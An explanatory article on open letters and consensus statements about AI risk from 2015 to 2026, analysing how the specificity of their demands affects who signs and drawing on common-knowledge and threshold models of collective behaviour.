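# Short Consensus Statements and Specific Policy Demands in AI Risk Advocacy

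## What separates a consensus statement from a specific demand?

Open letters and joint statements are one of the main ways people worried about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to get the attention of governments, companies and the public. Organisers write a text, invite researchers and public figures to sign it, and publish it with their names. Since 2015 they have done this more than a dozen times, on subjects from research funding to an outright ban on some kinds of AI. Each time, they first had to decide how much to ask for. People who agree on little else can sign a general sentence. Adding detail makes it clear what readers are being asked to do, but it also gives more people a reason not to sign.

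Two texts from the spring of 2023 show the difference. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released an open letter of about 600 words. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a 22-word statement for people to sign. *Statement on AI Risk* declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but did not ask anyone to stop, fund or forbid anything.

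The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the one-sentence May statement but not the March letter calling for a pause. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* (AISafety.info, 2025) names Elon Musk as the only AI company leader who backed the pause. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, also backed it, but the claim is correct about the largest developers.

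### Four levels of specificity

A consensus statement is written so that people who disagree on details can all sign it. Asking what would count as carrying it out helps show how specific it is.

In a *priority statement*, the signers hold that a risk deserves attention but request no particular act, so no event could settle whether governments had complied. The 22-word statement of May 2023 is the standard example.

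A *procedural demand* is a call for someone to negotiate, prepare or decide something, with the content of the result left open. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), led by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety and Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international "red lines", meaning uses or behaviours of AI that nobody may permit. The organisers offered examples, such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, but endorsed none of them. Anyone can check at the end of 2026 whether an agreement exists, but the call is not specific enough to show whether it is the agreement the signers had in mind.

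A *substantive demand* specifies the act or rule itself. The six-month pause is an example, since a laboratory either is or is not training a model more powerful than GPT-4.

A *detailed programme* lists several policies with thresholds, budgets or responsible bodies. One example is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The statement sets out which AI behaviours its signers considered out of bounds, and asks states to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. AGORA, a catalogue of AI governance documents, tags the text with eleven governance strategies.

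A statement's length does not determine how specific it is, though the examples above partly suggest a link. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 has an operative text of 30 words, barely longer than the 2023 sentence, yet it makes a very substantive demand. It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, to stay in place until there is broad scientific consensus that the work is safe and controllable, and strong public support. The red lines call runs to some 180 words but leaves the rules themselves to diplomats. Most of the text in the longer statements is explanation rather than demands.

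One text can also contain demands at several levels of specificity. Besides a six-month pause, the March 2023 letter called for seven kinds of governance, from auditing to liability for harm, but gave no budgets or thresholds for any of them. It is reasonable to classify the letter by the pause, which is what people remember.

### What organisers want from the names

Some organisers want a long list of signatories to show that the worry is common, while others want a few names that are hard to dismiss. Organisers of the red lines call invited people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement" and reviewed each submission before publishing it. An open form brings in more people but also more false signatures. The pause letter leaked before its planned release, and the Future of Life Institute (2023) admitted soon afterwards that someone had maliciously added the names of people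 who had never signed.

Press attention is a separate aim, and wording may matter less to it than organisers think. Fortune (2023) opened its report on the pause letter with Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the prince first in its headline. When employees of AI companies published a letter in July 2026, The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) stated that "the names are the story." Three reports are weak evidence, but they suggest that an organiser who mainly wants coverage should think first about who signs. Demanding one simple action also helps, because "six-month pause" fits in a headline, unlike a list of audit requirements.

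The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's statement explained that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to "open up discussion" and create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a thing, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A policy demand interferes with this purpose, because a professor who fears looking foolish needs a sentence she can endorse without also having to defend a moratorium. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. Most of the explanation was therefore outside the sentence that people signed.

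Lawmakers need the specifics that a consensus statement leaves out. A legislator who learns that hundreds of experts rank the risk from AI alongside nuclear war still does not know whether to license developers, fund research or ban a class of systems. To guide that choice, a demand must name an action, a body to carry it out and a threshold at which it applies. Experts who share the general concern may disagree with any of these.

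Adding detail to a statement can lose signers, but it does not always do so. Some people sign texts they do not wholly accept. The Future of Life Institute conceded that not all signatories of the pause letter agreed with it "a hundred percent", and was content with that. Other people presumably decline to sign a text that demands nothing because they see no point in it, so a specific demand could attract them. The early history of these letters gives a better idea of when added detail loses signers.

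### January 2015: a letter nobody could object to

The Future of Life Institute held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015 and issued an open letter shortly afterwards. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), counted more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signers. The institute's page for the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), later listed more than 11,000 signers.

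The signers recommended "expanded research" to ensure that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial, writing that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Almost the whole field supported this. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned about superintelligence, signed. So did Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory and a sceptic about existential risk, along with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and all three founders of DeepMind.

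The letter's omissions made this possible. It names benefits of AI, including an end to disease and poverty, but gives no examples of the "potential pitfalls". It does not mention extinction, a sum of money, a funder or a government. By the test above, it is close to a priority statement, with a mild recommendation addressed to no one in particular.

The contested topics went into the research agenda that came with the letter, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015). Its short-term topics include forecasts of job losses, liability for self-driving cars, and mathematical proof that software behaves as specified. Its long-term topics concern systems that might surpass humans at most cognitive tasks. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark argued for the long-term work without asserting that such systems were likely. They noted that estimates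 vary widely, that few researchers would confidently call the chance negligible, and that this is enough to justify a modest investment, much as people insure a house that will probably never burn down. A reader who put the probability at 2% and one who put it at 60% could both agree. On policy, they raised questions for research. They asked whether, if autonomous weapons ought to be banned, as some organisations had proposed, autonomy could be defined precisely enough and the ban could be enforced.

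The letter was mild but had a quick result. On 15 January Musk announced $10 million for research grants to put it into effect, according to Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign against autonomous weapons. It is hard to tell how much the wording contributed, since Musk had attended the conference and signed the letter himself.

### July 2015: a demand for a ban

Half a year later, some of the same people asked for much more. Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales announced an open letter on autonomous weapons at an AI conference in Buenos Aires in late July 2015. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported over 1,700 signatures from AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 from others. The researchers included 14 current and past presidents of professional societies. Stephen Hawking, Musk, Wozniak and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind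 also signed.

The letter specifically addressed weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. It gave armed quadcopters that hunt for people as an example, and excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. It argued that such weapons need no rare materials, would become cheap, and would soon reach terrorists and dictators. The last sentence demanded "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which Stop Killer Robots quoted in its account of the letter.

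The drafters did not explain what makes a weapon offensive, how much human control is meaningful, or who would inspect arsenals. In January, Russell and Tegmark had listed the definition of "meaningful human control" as an open research question, alongside enforcement. In July, they signed a letter calling for a ban that depended on the undefined phrase. These positions were compatible because diplomats could debate the definitions in talks that were already under way. Governments had discussed such weapons in Geneva that April, under the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, and Walsh told Communications of the ACM that the letter was meant to "help move the UN talks along". It could help by showing diplomats that the people who understood the technology wanted a ban at all.

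The 2015 open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons attracted many of the field's leaders, while the 2023 call for a pause failed to win over the heads of the largest companies. The 2015 letter gives part of the explanation. Its drafters wrote that few people in the field want to build such weapons, and that most would hate to see AI get a bad name because of those who do. Most signers were therefore supporting a ban on work they neither did nor wanted to do. A pause on training large models would have stopped the main work of the companies whose leaders were asked to support it. Hassabis signed the 2015 letter but not the 2023 one. Two cases cannot establish a rule, and AI had become a far bigger business in between, but they suggest a narrower version of the usual view, in which a specific demand loses the support of the people it would restrict but may lose few others.

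### 2017: the Asilomar Principles

The institute's next large project tried to find out how much detail a broad group would accept. In January 2017 it brought researchers and industry leaders to Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers collected existing views on managing AI, condensed them into a list of principles, surveyed the attendees in advance and revised the list. Small groups at the conference then rewrote it, sometimes producing rival versions of one principle. At the end all attendees voted on every version, and the organisers kept only those that at least 90% supported. The discussions were often contentious, Gizmodo reported, and the organisers had deliberately set a high threshold.

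The final *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) consist of 23 principles: five on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. According to the count published with the text, about 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others had signed, including leaders of AI laboratories and, again, LeCun.

The threshold was less demanding than it sounds, because it applied to each principle separately. If every principle had won exactly 90% and objections had fallen at random, only about 9% of the attendees would have accepted all 23 (0.9^23 ≈ 0.09). Real objections cluster in the same people, so the true share was probably much higher, but the rule didn't require it, and at least one signer was openly uneasy. The principle on "capability caution" advises against strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI because there is no consensus. Dan Weld, a computer scientist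 at the University of Washington, agreed with it as a scientist but said it "bothers me", because he read into it a hint that superhuman AI was near, which he considered a distraction from job loss and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, who also signed, took the same words as support for assuming that AI will become maximally capable and preparing for that.

Other principles are also worded so that people who disagree can accept them. One requires planning for catastrophic risks that is "commensurate with their expected impact", so a person who expects no impact commits to nothing. On weapons, the list says only that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons "should be avoided", which is weaker than the ban proposed in 2015. No treaty had followed by September 2026, when ministers and UN officials were still calling on states to begin negotiating one. The list contains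 no deadlines, enforcement or named authority. It also reflects who attended the meeting. Blue and Hogan, two Canadian scholars, call for a critical examination of the principles because so many of the signers were wealthy and powerful. They note that the Asilomar model, first developed by biologists, has a reputation for containing public controversy as well as for promoting expert agreement.

The Asilomar principles obliged no one in 2017, but people still found uses for them. The California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) is a resolution that reproduces all 23. The pause letter of the same year relied on the text more heavily. It quoted the principle that advanced AI "should be planned for and managed with commensurate care and resources", observed that nobody was doing this, and on that basis asked laboratories to stop.

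### Statements from 2023 to 2026

- March 2023: signers of *Pause Giant AI Experiments* call for a six-month halt to training the largest models.
- May 2023: the *Statement on AI Risk* ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- October 2023: Encode Justice, a youth organisation, and the Future of Life Institute request three specific US policies.
- February 2024: The Elders, a group of former statesmen, and the same institute ask leaders to act on AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons.
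- March 2024: IDAIS scientists publish their red lines.
- June 2024: AI company employees seek protection from retaliation, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.
- September 2025: the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* sets governments a deadline of the end of 2026.
- October 2025: the *Statement on Superintelligence* demands a conditional prohibition.
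- March 2026: unions, religious groups and AI safety organisations endorse *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).
- July 2026: Nobel laureates meeting in Rome urge leaders to halt the AI and nuclear arms races, as Diaz-Maurin (2026) reports in *AI for peace*.
- July 2026: in *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 AI company employees ask the US government to help develop ways to slow AI later, if necessary.
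- October 2026: about 400 scientists call for an international body to oversee advanced AI, according to Antonelli (2026), in *Cientistas pedem órgão global para fiscalizar sistemas de IA avançada*.

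## Why was the 2023 Statement on AI Risk only one sentence long?

The Center for AI Safety published its statement on 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter. In its single sentence, the signers declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and they place this risk "alongside" other threats to society as a whole, "such as" pandemics and nuclear war.

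The preamble to the statement is milder than the statement itself. In it, the Center for AI Safety acknowledged that experts, journalists, policymakers and the public were already discussing many urgent risks from AI. Its stated aims are open discussion and common knowledge, and it refers to people who take "some of" the most severe risks seriously. It does not use the word "extinction", so someone could agree with all of it and still refuse to sign the statement. The organisers kept their text short, but they did not make it as weak as they could have.

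### How the organisers explained it

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told a committee of Canada's House of Commons that he initiated the statement. Krueger, who was at Cambridge in 2023, proposed a single sentence instead of a longer letter to draw a broader consensus. He had worried about extinction since 2012, and when he entered the field he hoped to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry, but he found that hardly anyone was thinking about it. For most of his career, he said, extinction was a "taboo topic" and researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it. The open letter of January 2015 is consistent with his account, since thousands of researchers signed it without having to endorse any claim about extinction.

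Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, described a similar silence to the New York Times. He called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). He thought many people, even within AI, were wrong to believe that there were just "a handful of doomers".

Hendrycks gave two reasons for keeping the text so short. He thought a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would dilute the message, and he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the exact risks or the remedies. With a longer text, he told Fortune, people "might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). The second reason probably mattered more, because a single clear demand would not have diluted the message. The pause letter made one, and the heads of the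 largest AI companies did not sign it. To get their names, the organisers had to leave out the remedy altogether. A single sentence could still tell the public about the danger, and Hendrycks told Australia's ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (Vincent, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*).

The organisers first showed the text to a few well-known scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Roose reported that it then reached several of the major AI companies, where some employees signed. Employees who might have hesitated to sign first could presumably see that Hinton already had. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day of release. Yann LeCun, who had supported the 2015 letter and now led Meta's AI research, had not signed. The Center for AI Safety's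 *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that no leader from Meta had.

The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, which protected it from the false names that had embarrassed the organisers of the pause letter but also slowed publication. A commenter on *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, the announcement on the web forum LessWrong, complained that new signers could not find their names on the list. He added that many academics would find it more useful to know who had signed at their own university than to see Hinton's name.

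### What each phrase leaves open

"Mitigating" is the only word in the statement that describes what anyone should do. A signer could mean safety research, licences for developers or a worldwide halt, and doesn't have to say how far the risk should fall. Even critics could accept this much. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI, wrote in Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”* that he too was "in favour of reducing any risk". Signers do have to believe that people can reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

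The organisers used the phrase "the risk of extinction from AI" to avoid the questions on which experts differ most. They gave no probability or date, and they left open whether the danger comes from systems that escape human control or from people who use AI to make weapons. A researcher who puts the chance at 1% and another who puts it at 50% can both sign. Still, "the risk" presupposes that there is one, and the organisers chose "extinction", the strongest available noun, when "catastrophe" would have upset fewer people. Cristianini thought such wording was bound to create alarm and wanted the authors to explain their concerns. A commenter on LessWrong doubted that the signers all meant the same thing, because he had seen people discuss the risk in terms of deepfakes, autonomous weapons and engineered germs. He suggested asking each signer to rate a list of risks by probability. That would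 have given the public more information, but it would also have revealed the disagreements that the organisers wanted to set aside.

The statement calls mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", not the top one, so signers did not have to rank it first. The words "should be" also do not oblige any particular government or company to act. Some readers nevertheless took the phrase as a strong claim. Lazar, Narayanan and Howard (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that global priorities should be the "most important, and urgent" problems that humanity faces. They believed that most signers expected runaway AI to require a scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee, and argued that, if so, harms AI was already causing deserved more weight. The organisers' publicity supports the strong reading. The Center for AI Safety's press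 release called extinction from AI "one of the world's most important problems", and Hendrycks asked for as much effort as the world had devoted to reducing the risk of nuclear war.

The word "alongside" meant that signers did not have to call AI worse than a pandemic or propose moving money from one problem to another. This made the statement easier to sign for people such as the environmentalist Bill McKibben. When Meyer asked whether he risked drawing attention away from the climate, McKibben replied that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time. The statement does not mention climate change, but "such as" leaves its list of risks open. It still claims that the risk from AI is on the same scale as nuclear war. One LessWrong commenter thought even this was too weak, arguing that a nuclear war could not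 kill everyone.

Two days after the statement's release, the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had signed it, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had understood its main point to be that AI belonged with pandemics and nuclear weapons, as a risk that deserved about as much effort as future pandemics get, which he called "a really low bar". The headlines about extinction surprised him. He admitted that he should have paid attention to that word, and added that he should learn not to sign group statements. Schneier was one of hundreds of signers and may have been unusually careless or unusually candid, but his case shows that keeping the statement to 22 words did not guarantee that every signer agreed AI posed a risk of extinction.

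### Why each extra clause costs signers

A hypothetical example helps explain why Hendrycks feared a menu of 30 interventions. Suppose 90% of experts accept any given clause, their opinions on different clauses are independent, and nobody signs a text that contains a clause they reject. Then 90% could sign a statement with one clause, but only about 35% could sign one with ten (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35), and about 4% could sign one with thirty (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04).

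Real opinions are correlated, so the loss is smaller. A person who rejects licences for AI developers because she distrusts regulators will probably reject compulsory audits too. Once the organisers have lost her signature over licences, they lose nothing more by adding audits. Suppose that 80% of the experts are sympathisers who accept each clause with a probability of 98%, and 20% are sceptics who accept each with a probability of 58%. Average support for a clause is still 90%, but now 65% of the experts can sign ten clauses and 44% can sign thirty. At the extreme, if one tenth of the experts reject every clause and the rest accept every clause, length makes no difference.

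| Clauses in the text | Independent opinions | Sympathisers and sceptics | Same 10% reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% | 90% |
| 30 | 4% | 44% | 90% |

(All figures are invented.)

Organisers should therefore worry less about the number of clauses than about the first clause of each contested kind. A tenth technical detail may put off very few more signatories if the first nine have already put off everyone who dislikes such details.

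Percentages also understate the problem for organisers who need particular people. If they want three chief executives, and each has an independent 90% chance of accepting any clause, there is a 73% chance that all three can sign a statement with one clause and a 4% chance with ten. A LessWrong commenter also argued that the more a text contains, the more likely it is that someone the organisers want will disagree with it. He had helped run a petition against the New York Times's plan to reveal a blogger's name. The petitioners stayed out of the wider quarrel with the newspaper, and he knew that more prominent people had signed as a result.

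### The objection that signing cost company leaders nothing

The same vagueness drew criticism. Meyer had "no doubt" that the lack of detail attracted people like Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, because they could advertise the power of their technology without accepting any limit on what they did next. Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer observed that the new statement had even less nuance but did not call for a pause. Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction* objected that the people giving the warning were profiting from the technology.

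The criticism is fair on policy, since nobody could later accuse a signer of breaking a promise. It is less convincing about Altman's motives, because he was proposing policies himself at the time. Roose noted that a week earlier Altman and two colleagues had called for cooperation among the leading developers, more technical research and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Altman also supported government licences for makers of the most capable models. He was therefore willing to name measures, but not to endorse one that would have halted his company's main work within weeks. It is harder to judge how much such a signature reveals about a person's beliefs, and the answer may differ for a junior researcher who feared the taboo that Krueger described.

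Hendrycks told Fortune he hoped the statement would inspire "additional thought on policies that could actually reduce these risks". The plan was to agree on the problem first and argue about remedies afterwards, but the text did not commit the signers to that second step.

Krueger has since taken it himself, calling in the same testimony for immediate action to slow or pause AI development internationally and suggesting getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. His new organisation, Evitable, seeks "enforceable, international limits on AI capabilities", according to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. It is hard to imagine Altman signing a text that called for closing chip factories. Yet Krueger had mentioned the statement and its most famous signers to the committee just minutes before making these demands, and a listener could easily have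 thought that Hinton and the others supported them too.

### The economists' statement of July 2026

On 13 July 2026, four economists used the same design for a statement on AI and the economy, *We Must Act Now*. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, who had signed the 2023 statement, organised it with Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Tom Cunningham of the evaluation group METR, and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia. Korinek was on leave to lead economic research at Anthropic (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*).

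Their text has 88 words, four times as many as the 2023 sentence, and makes three points. The first is that AI "may become radically more powerful" within ten years. The second is that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks such as large-scale job losses and opportunities such as major gains in living standards. The third is that economists, policymakers and technology leaders "must act now" to understand the economics and to create "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that will "steer" AI towards complementing people and serving society. The third point is more of a demand than anything in the 2023 sentence because it specifies who should act. But nobody could check whether they had done so, so the text is still close to a priority statement.

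More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed at the start, including 16 Nobel laureates. Within days there were nearly 2,000 signatories, ranging from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*. Axios attributed the broad agreement to the text being "tight and vague".

The organisers talked mostly about urgency and ignorance. In the release of Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Korinek argued that steam, electricity and computers had given societies decades to adapt while AI might give them a few years, so that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Cunningham compared the situation to driving in fog. These reasons suit a statement that proposes no measures, because people who admit they cannot see far ahead are poorly placed to prescribe much. According to Platformer's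 *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet*, Brynjolfsson told the New York Times that he wanted economists and policymakers to take the disruption more seriously, and that better data was among his highest priorities. A request for better data would have been specific and fairly uncontroversial, but the organisers left even that out of the statement.

Some of the people the organisers approached refused to sign because the statement proposed nothing. The economics writer Noah Smith explained in Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this* that he could not find a single policy he would be recommending. He reasoned that the organisers might publish a second statement with specifics, and that few people would remember who had signed only the first, so he would in effect be endorsing unknown proposals. He said he would consider signing if they added detail.

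Others refused to sign because of what little the text proposed. Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's co-author and friend, went through it clause by clause in geekway's *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*. He would have put the first point more strongly, doubted the "vastly shorter" time frame, disliked seeing the risks listed before the benefits, and welcomed the call to understand the economics. He objected to "steer", which he took as a call to govern technology before anyone knows its effects. In his own version, he replaced that passage with a call for the capabilities to respond quickly to whatever challenges AI brings. David Henderson, in *This is something*, accepted the first two points but objected to the same verb because it sounded to him like government control. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution mocked it on X, and Smith called steering AI "a bad policy idea".

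These objections are highly correlated. The four critics all distrust attempts to direct a technology in advance, and they all objected to the same clause. If their opinions had been independent, they would probably have objected to different ones. People who publish their refusals are not a random sample, and two free-market economists, Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, did sign, to Henderson's disappointment. Deleting a dozen words might have satisfied most of these critics.

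It might also have lost Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate. *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described him as the field's most rigorous sceptic of claims about AI and productivity. In a post that Smith quoted, Acemoglu wrote that he could not have signed the initial version, that he helped revise it, and that he wholeheartedly agreed with the ending. He did not say which words he had changed. Smith guessed that they were the ones about steering. If so, Acemoglu signed because of the same clause that kept Brynjolfsson's co-author from signing.

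## How can a statement that demands nothing change what people say?

The Center for AI Safety hoped that its one-sentence statement in 2023 would create common knowledge. A statement can do this without telling readers anything new about AI. A researcher who already feared extinction from AI could read the 22 words, keep the same opinion of the technology, and still conclude that it had become safer to voice that opinion. Philosophers and social scientists had studied this effect for decades in other settings, from riots to television advertising.

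### Shared belief and common knowledge

Suppose two researchers at the same company, Ruth and Omar, both think its next model is unsafe. If both object at Monday's meeting, the managers will listen and each of them gains 1. If only one objects, that person looks foolish and loses 3. Anyone who stays silent gets 0. If p is the chance that the other person objects, each researcher's expected gain from objecting is p − 3(1 − p), which is above zero only if p is more than 75%.

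A colleague then tells Ruth in confidence that Omar is worried, and tells Omar in confidence that Ruth is. Both now know that both are worried, but Ruth doesn't know that Omar has heard about her. He may expect to stand alone and keep quiet, so she keeps quiet too, and Omar reasons the same way. The colleague could tell each of them what the other has heard, but this only moves the doubt up a level, because Ruth still can't tell whether Omar knows that she knows he has heard. Saying "you're both worried" with both of them in the room removes every level of doubt at once. This common knowledge makes it possible for them to speak together, but they might still stay silent if each expects the other to lose their nerve.

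The philosopher David Lewis set out the idea of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969), a study of how people settle on practices such as driving on one side of the road without making an agreement. Lewis showed that common knowledge doesn't require people to think through an endless chain of "I know that you know", which nobody could do. In his definition, a proposition is common knowledge in a group if some state of affairs meets three conditions: everyone has reason to believe that the state of affairs holds, it indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe this, and it indicates to everyone that the proposition is true. Unlike a hundred confidential conversations, a page of signatures on a well-known website can meet these conditions, if readers can assume that their colleagues have seen it too.

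Michael Chwe, a political scientist, applied this to ceremonies and advertising in *Rational Ritual* (2001). He found that makers of products that people want more when others have them, such as computers, paid more per viewer to advertise on the most popular television programmes. Someone who sees an advertisement during the Super Bowl knows that millions of others are watching it, while the same number of viewers scattered over obscure programmes would not know about one another. So one story that the whole field reads helps the organisers of a statement more than many stories that reach a few people each.

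In *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...* (2025), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people rarely reason through the levels, and instead sense common knowledge when something is conspicuous. He had helped test this in an experiment reported in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014). Participants chose between a safe payment for working alone and a larger one that they would get only if a partner made the same choice. They took the risk far more often after a public announcement over a loudspeaker than after private messages, even when the messages also told them what the partner knew. Pinker adds that people often try to prevent common knowledge by using hints and euphemisms, which let two people share a belief without either having to act on it.

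### Why a common opinion can look rare

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's beliefs in public because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he describes a person who weighs three things before speaking: the result she wants, the discomfort of hiding her opinion, and the damage to her reputation. The damage shrinks as more people say the same thing, so the opinions people express in public can stay the same for years and then change within weeks, although hardly anyone has changed their mind. Kuran's main example is Eastern Europe in 1989, where the collapse of communist rule surprised dissidents as well as governments, because people who hid their opinions also hid how close they were to voicing them.

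Kuran also described a slower effect. People who never hear an argument in public are unlikely to be convinced by it, so silence eventually reduces the number who hold the opinion even in private. Krueger's recollection that hardly anyone in his field was thinking about extinction in 2012 may partly reflect this.

When many people falsify their preferences, the result is usually pluralistic ignorance, in which people wrongly think their own view is rare. Each person knows why she is silent but assumes that other people's silence reflects their real views. *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (Prentice and Miller, 1993) found that Princeton students were less comfortable with drinking on campus than they believed the average student to be.

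Correcting people's mistaken beliefs about what others think can change their behaviour. For *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) surveyed young married men in Riyadh. Most privately thought that women should be free to work outside the home, and most underestimated how many of the others agreed. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure. Of those men, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest. The researchers had only reported a number, without arguing for anything, and the organisers of a consensus statement hope to do roughly the same with a list of names.

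### Ten researchers and their thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each person in a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose ten researchers are all worried about AI. The first will say so whatever anyone else does, the second will once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first speaks, which prompts the second, then those two prompt the third, and this continues until all ten have spoken.

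If the second researcher were slightly more timid and needed two others to speak before her instead of one, the first researcher would speak and nobody would follow, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two. The two groups hold the same opinions and differ only in how many speakers one person needs, yet an observer would see unanimous alarm in the first group and a lone crank in the second. The number of people who speak is therefore a poor guide to how many agree. Granovetter made the same point about crowds of rioters.

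An organiser can get everyone in the second group to sign by collecting the names privately. She asks each researcher how many others must sign, promises to publish no names until everyone's condition is met, and then releases all the names together, so nobody has to go second. Each of the ten appears beside nine others, which is enough even for the most cautious.

Wording matters when it changes the thresholds. Suppose the organiser adds a phrase that makes signing a little riskier, and everyone now wants one more companion. Even the boldest researcher is then waiting for one other person, so nobody starts. Collecting signatures privately fails too. To publish a group of n people, the organiser needs at least n people who each require n − 1 others or fewer. With thresholds from 1 to 10, only n − 1 people meet that condition, so she is always one signature short. If she recruited someone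 from outside who would sign unconditionally, all ten would follow.

| Others each researcher requires | Signing openly, one by one | Names collected privately, published together |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 … 9 | 10 sign | 10 sign |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 … 9 | 1 signs | 10 sign |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 … 10 | nobody signs | nobody signs |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 … 10, plus an outsider who requires nobody | 11 sign | 11 sign |

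The organisers of the 2023 statement used both remedies. Hinton, one of the first people they approached, no longer had an employer that his signature might embarrass, and they released the names together. Unlike the ten people in the example, real people give some names more weight than others, and Hinton's may influence them as much as those of fifty strangers.

### What this implies for the wording

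Lewis's conditions favour a short text. A list of names creates common knowledge of an opinion only if readers know what the opinion is and can assume that other readers know too. Newspapers could print the whole 2023 statement in their reports, so most people who had heard of it had probably read it. Someone who read the 600-word pause letter could not assume that her colleagues had too. Even a short text can be misread, though, as when Schneier signed the 22-word statement and overlooked its most important word.

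Readers also have to see who signed. A young researcher would learn from an anonymous total that other people are worried, but not whether they include the people who will decide on her next job. The LessWrong commenter who asked for names from his own university understood this.

The theory does not favour texts simply because they make no demands. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 makes a demand and is almost as easy to memorise as the 2023 sentence. A demand matters because it can raise people's thresholds for signing. Someone who would express concern alongside three colleagues may want ten before she calls for a ban. An extra clause can therefore lose organisers both the people who reject it and people who agree with every word but want more company. In a chain like the one above, organisers can lose everyone this way.

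### What researchers believed before and after the statement

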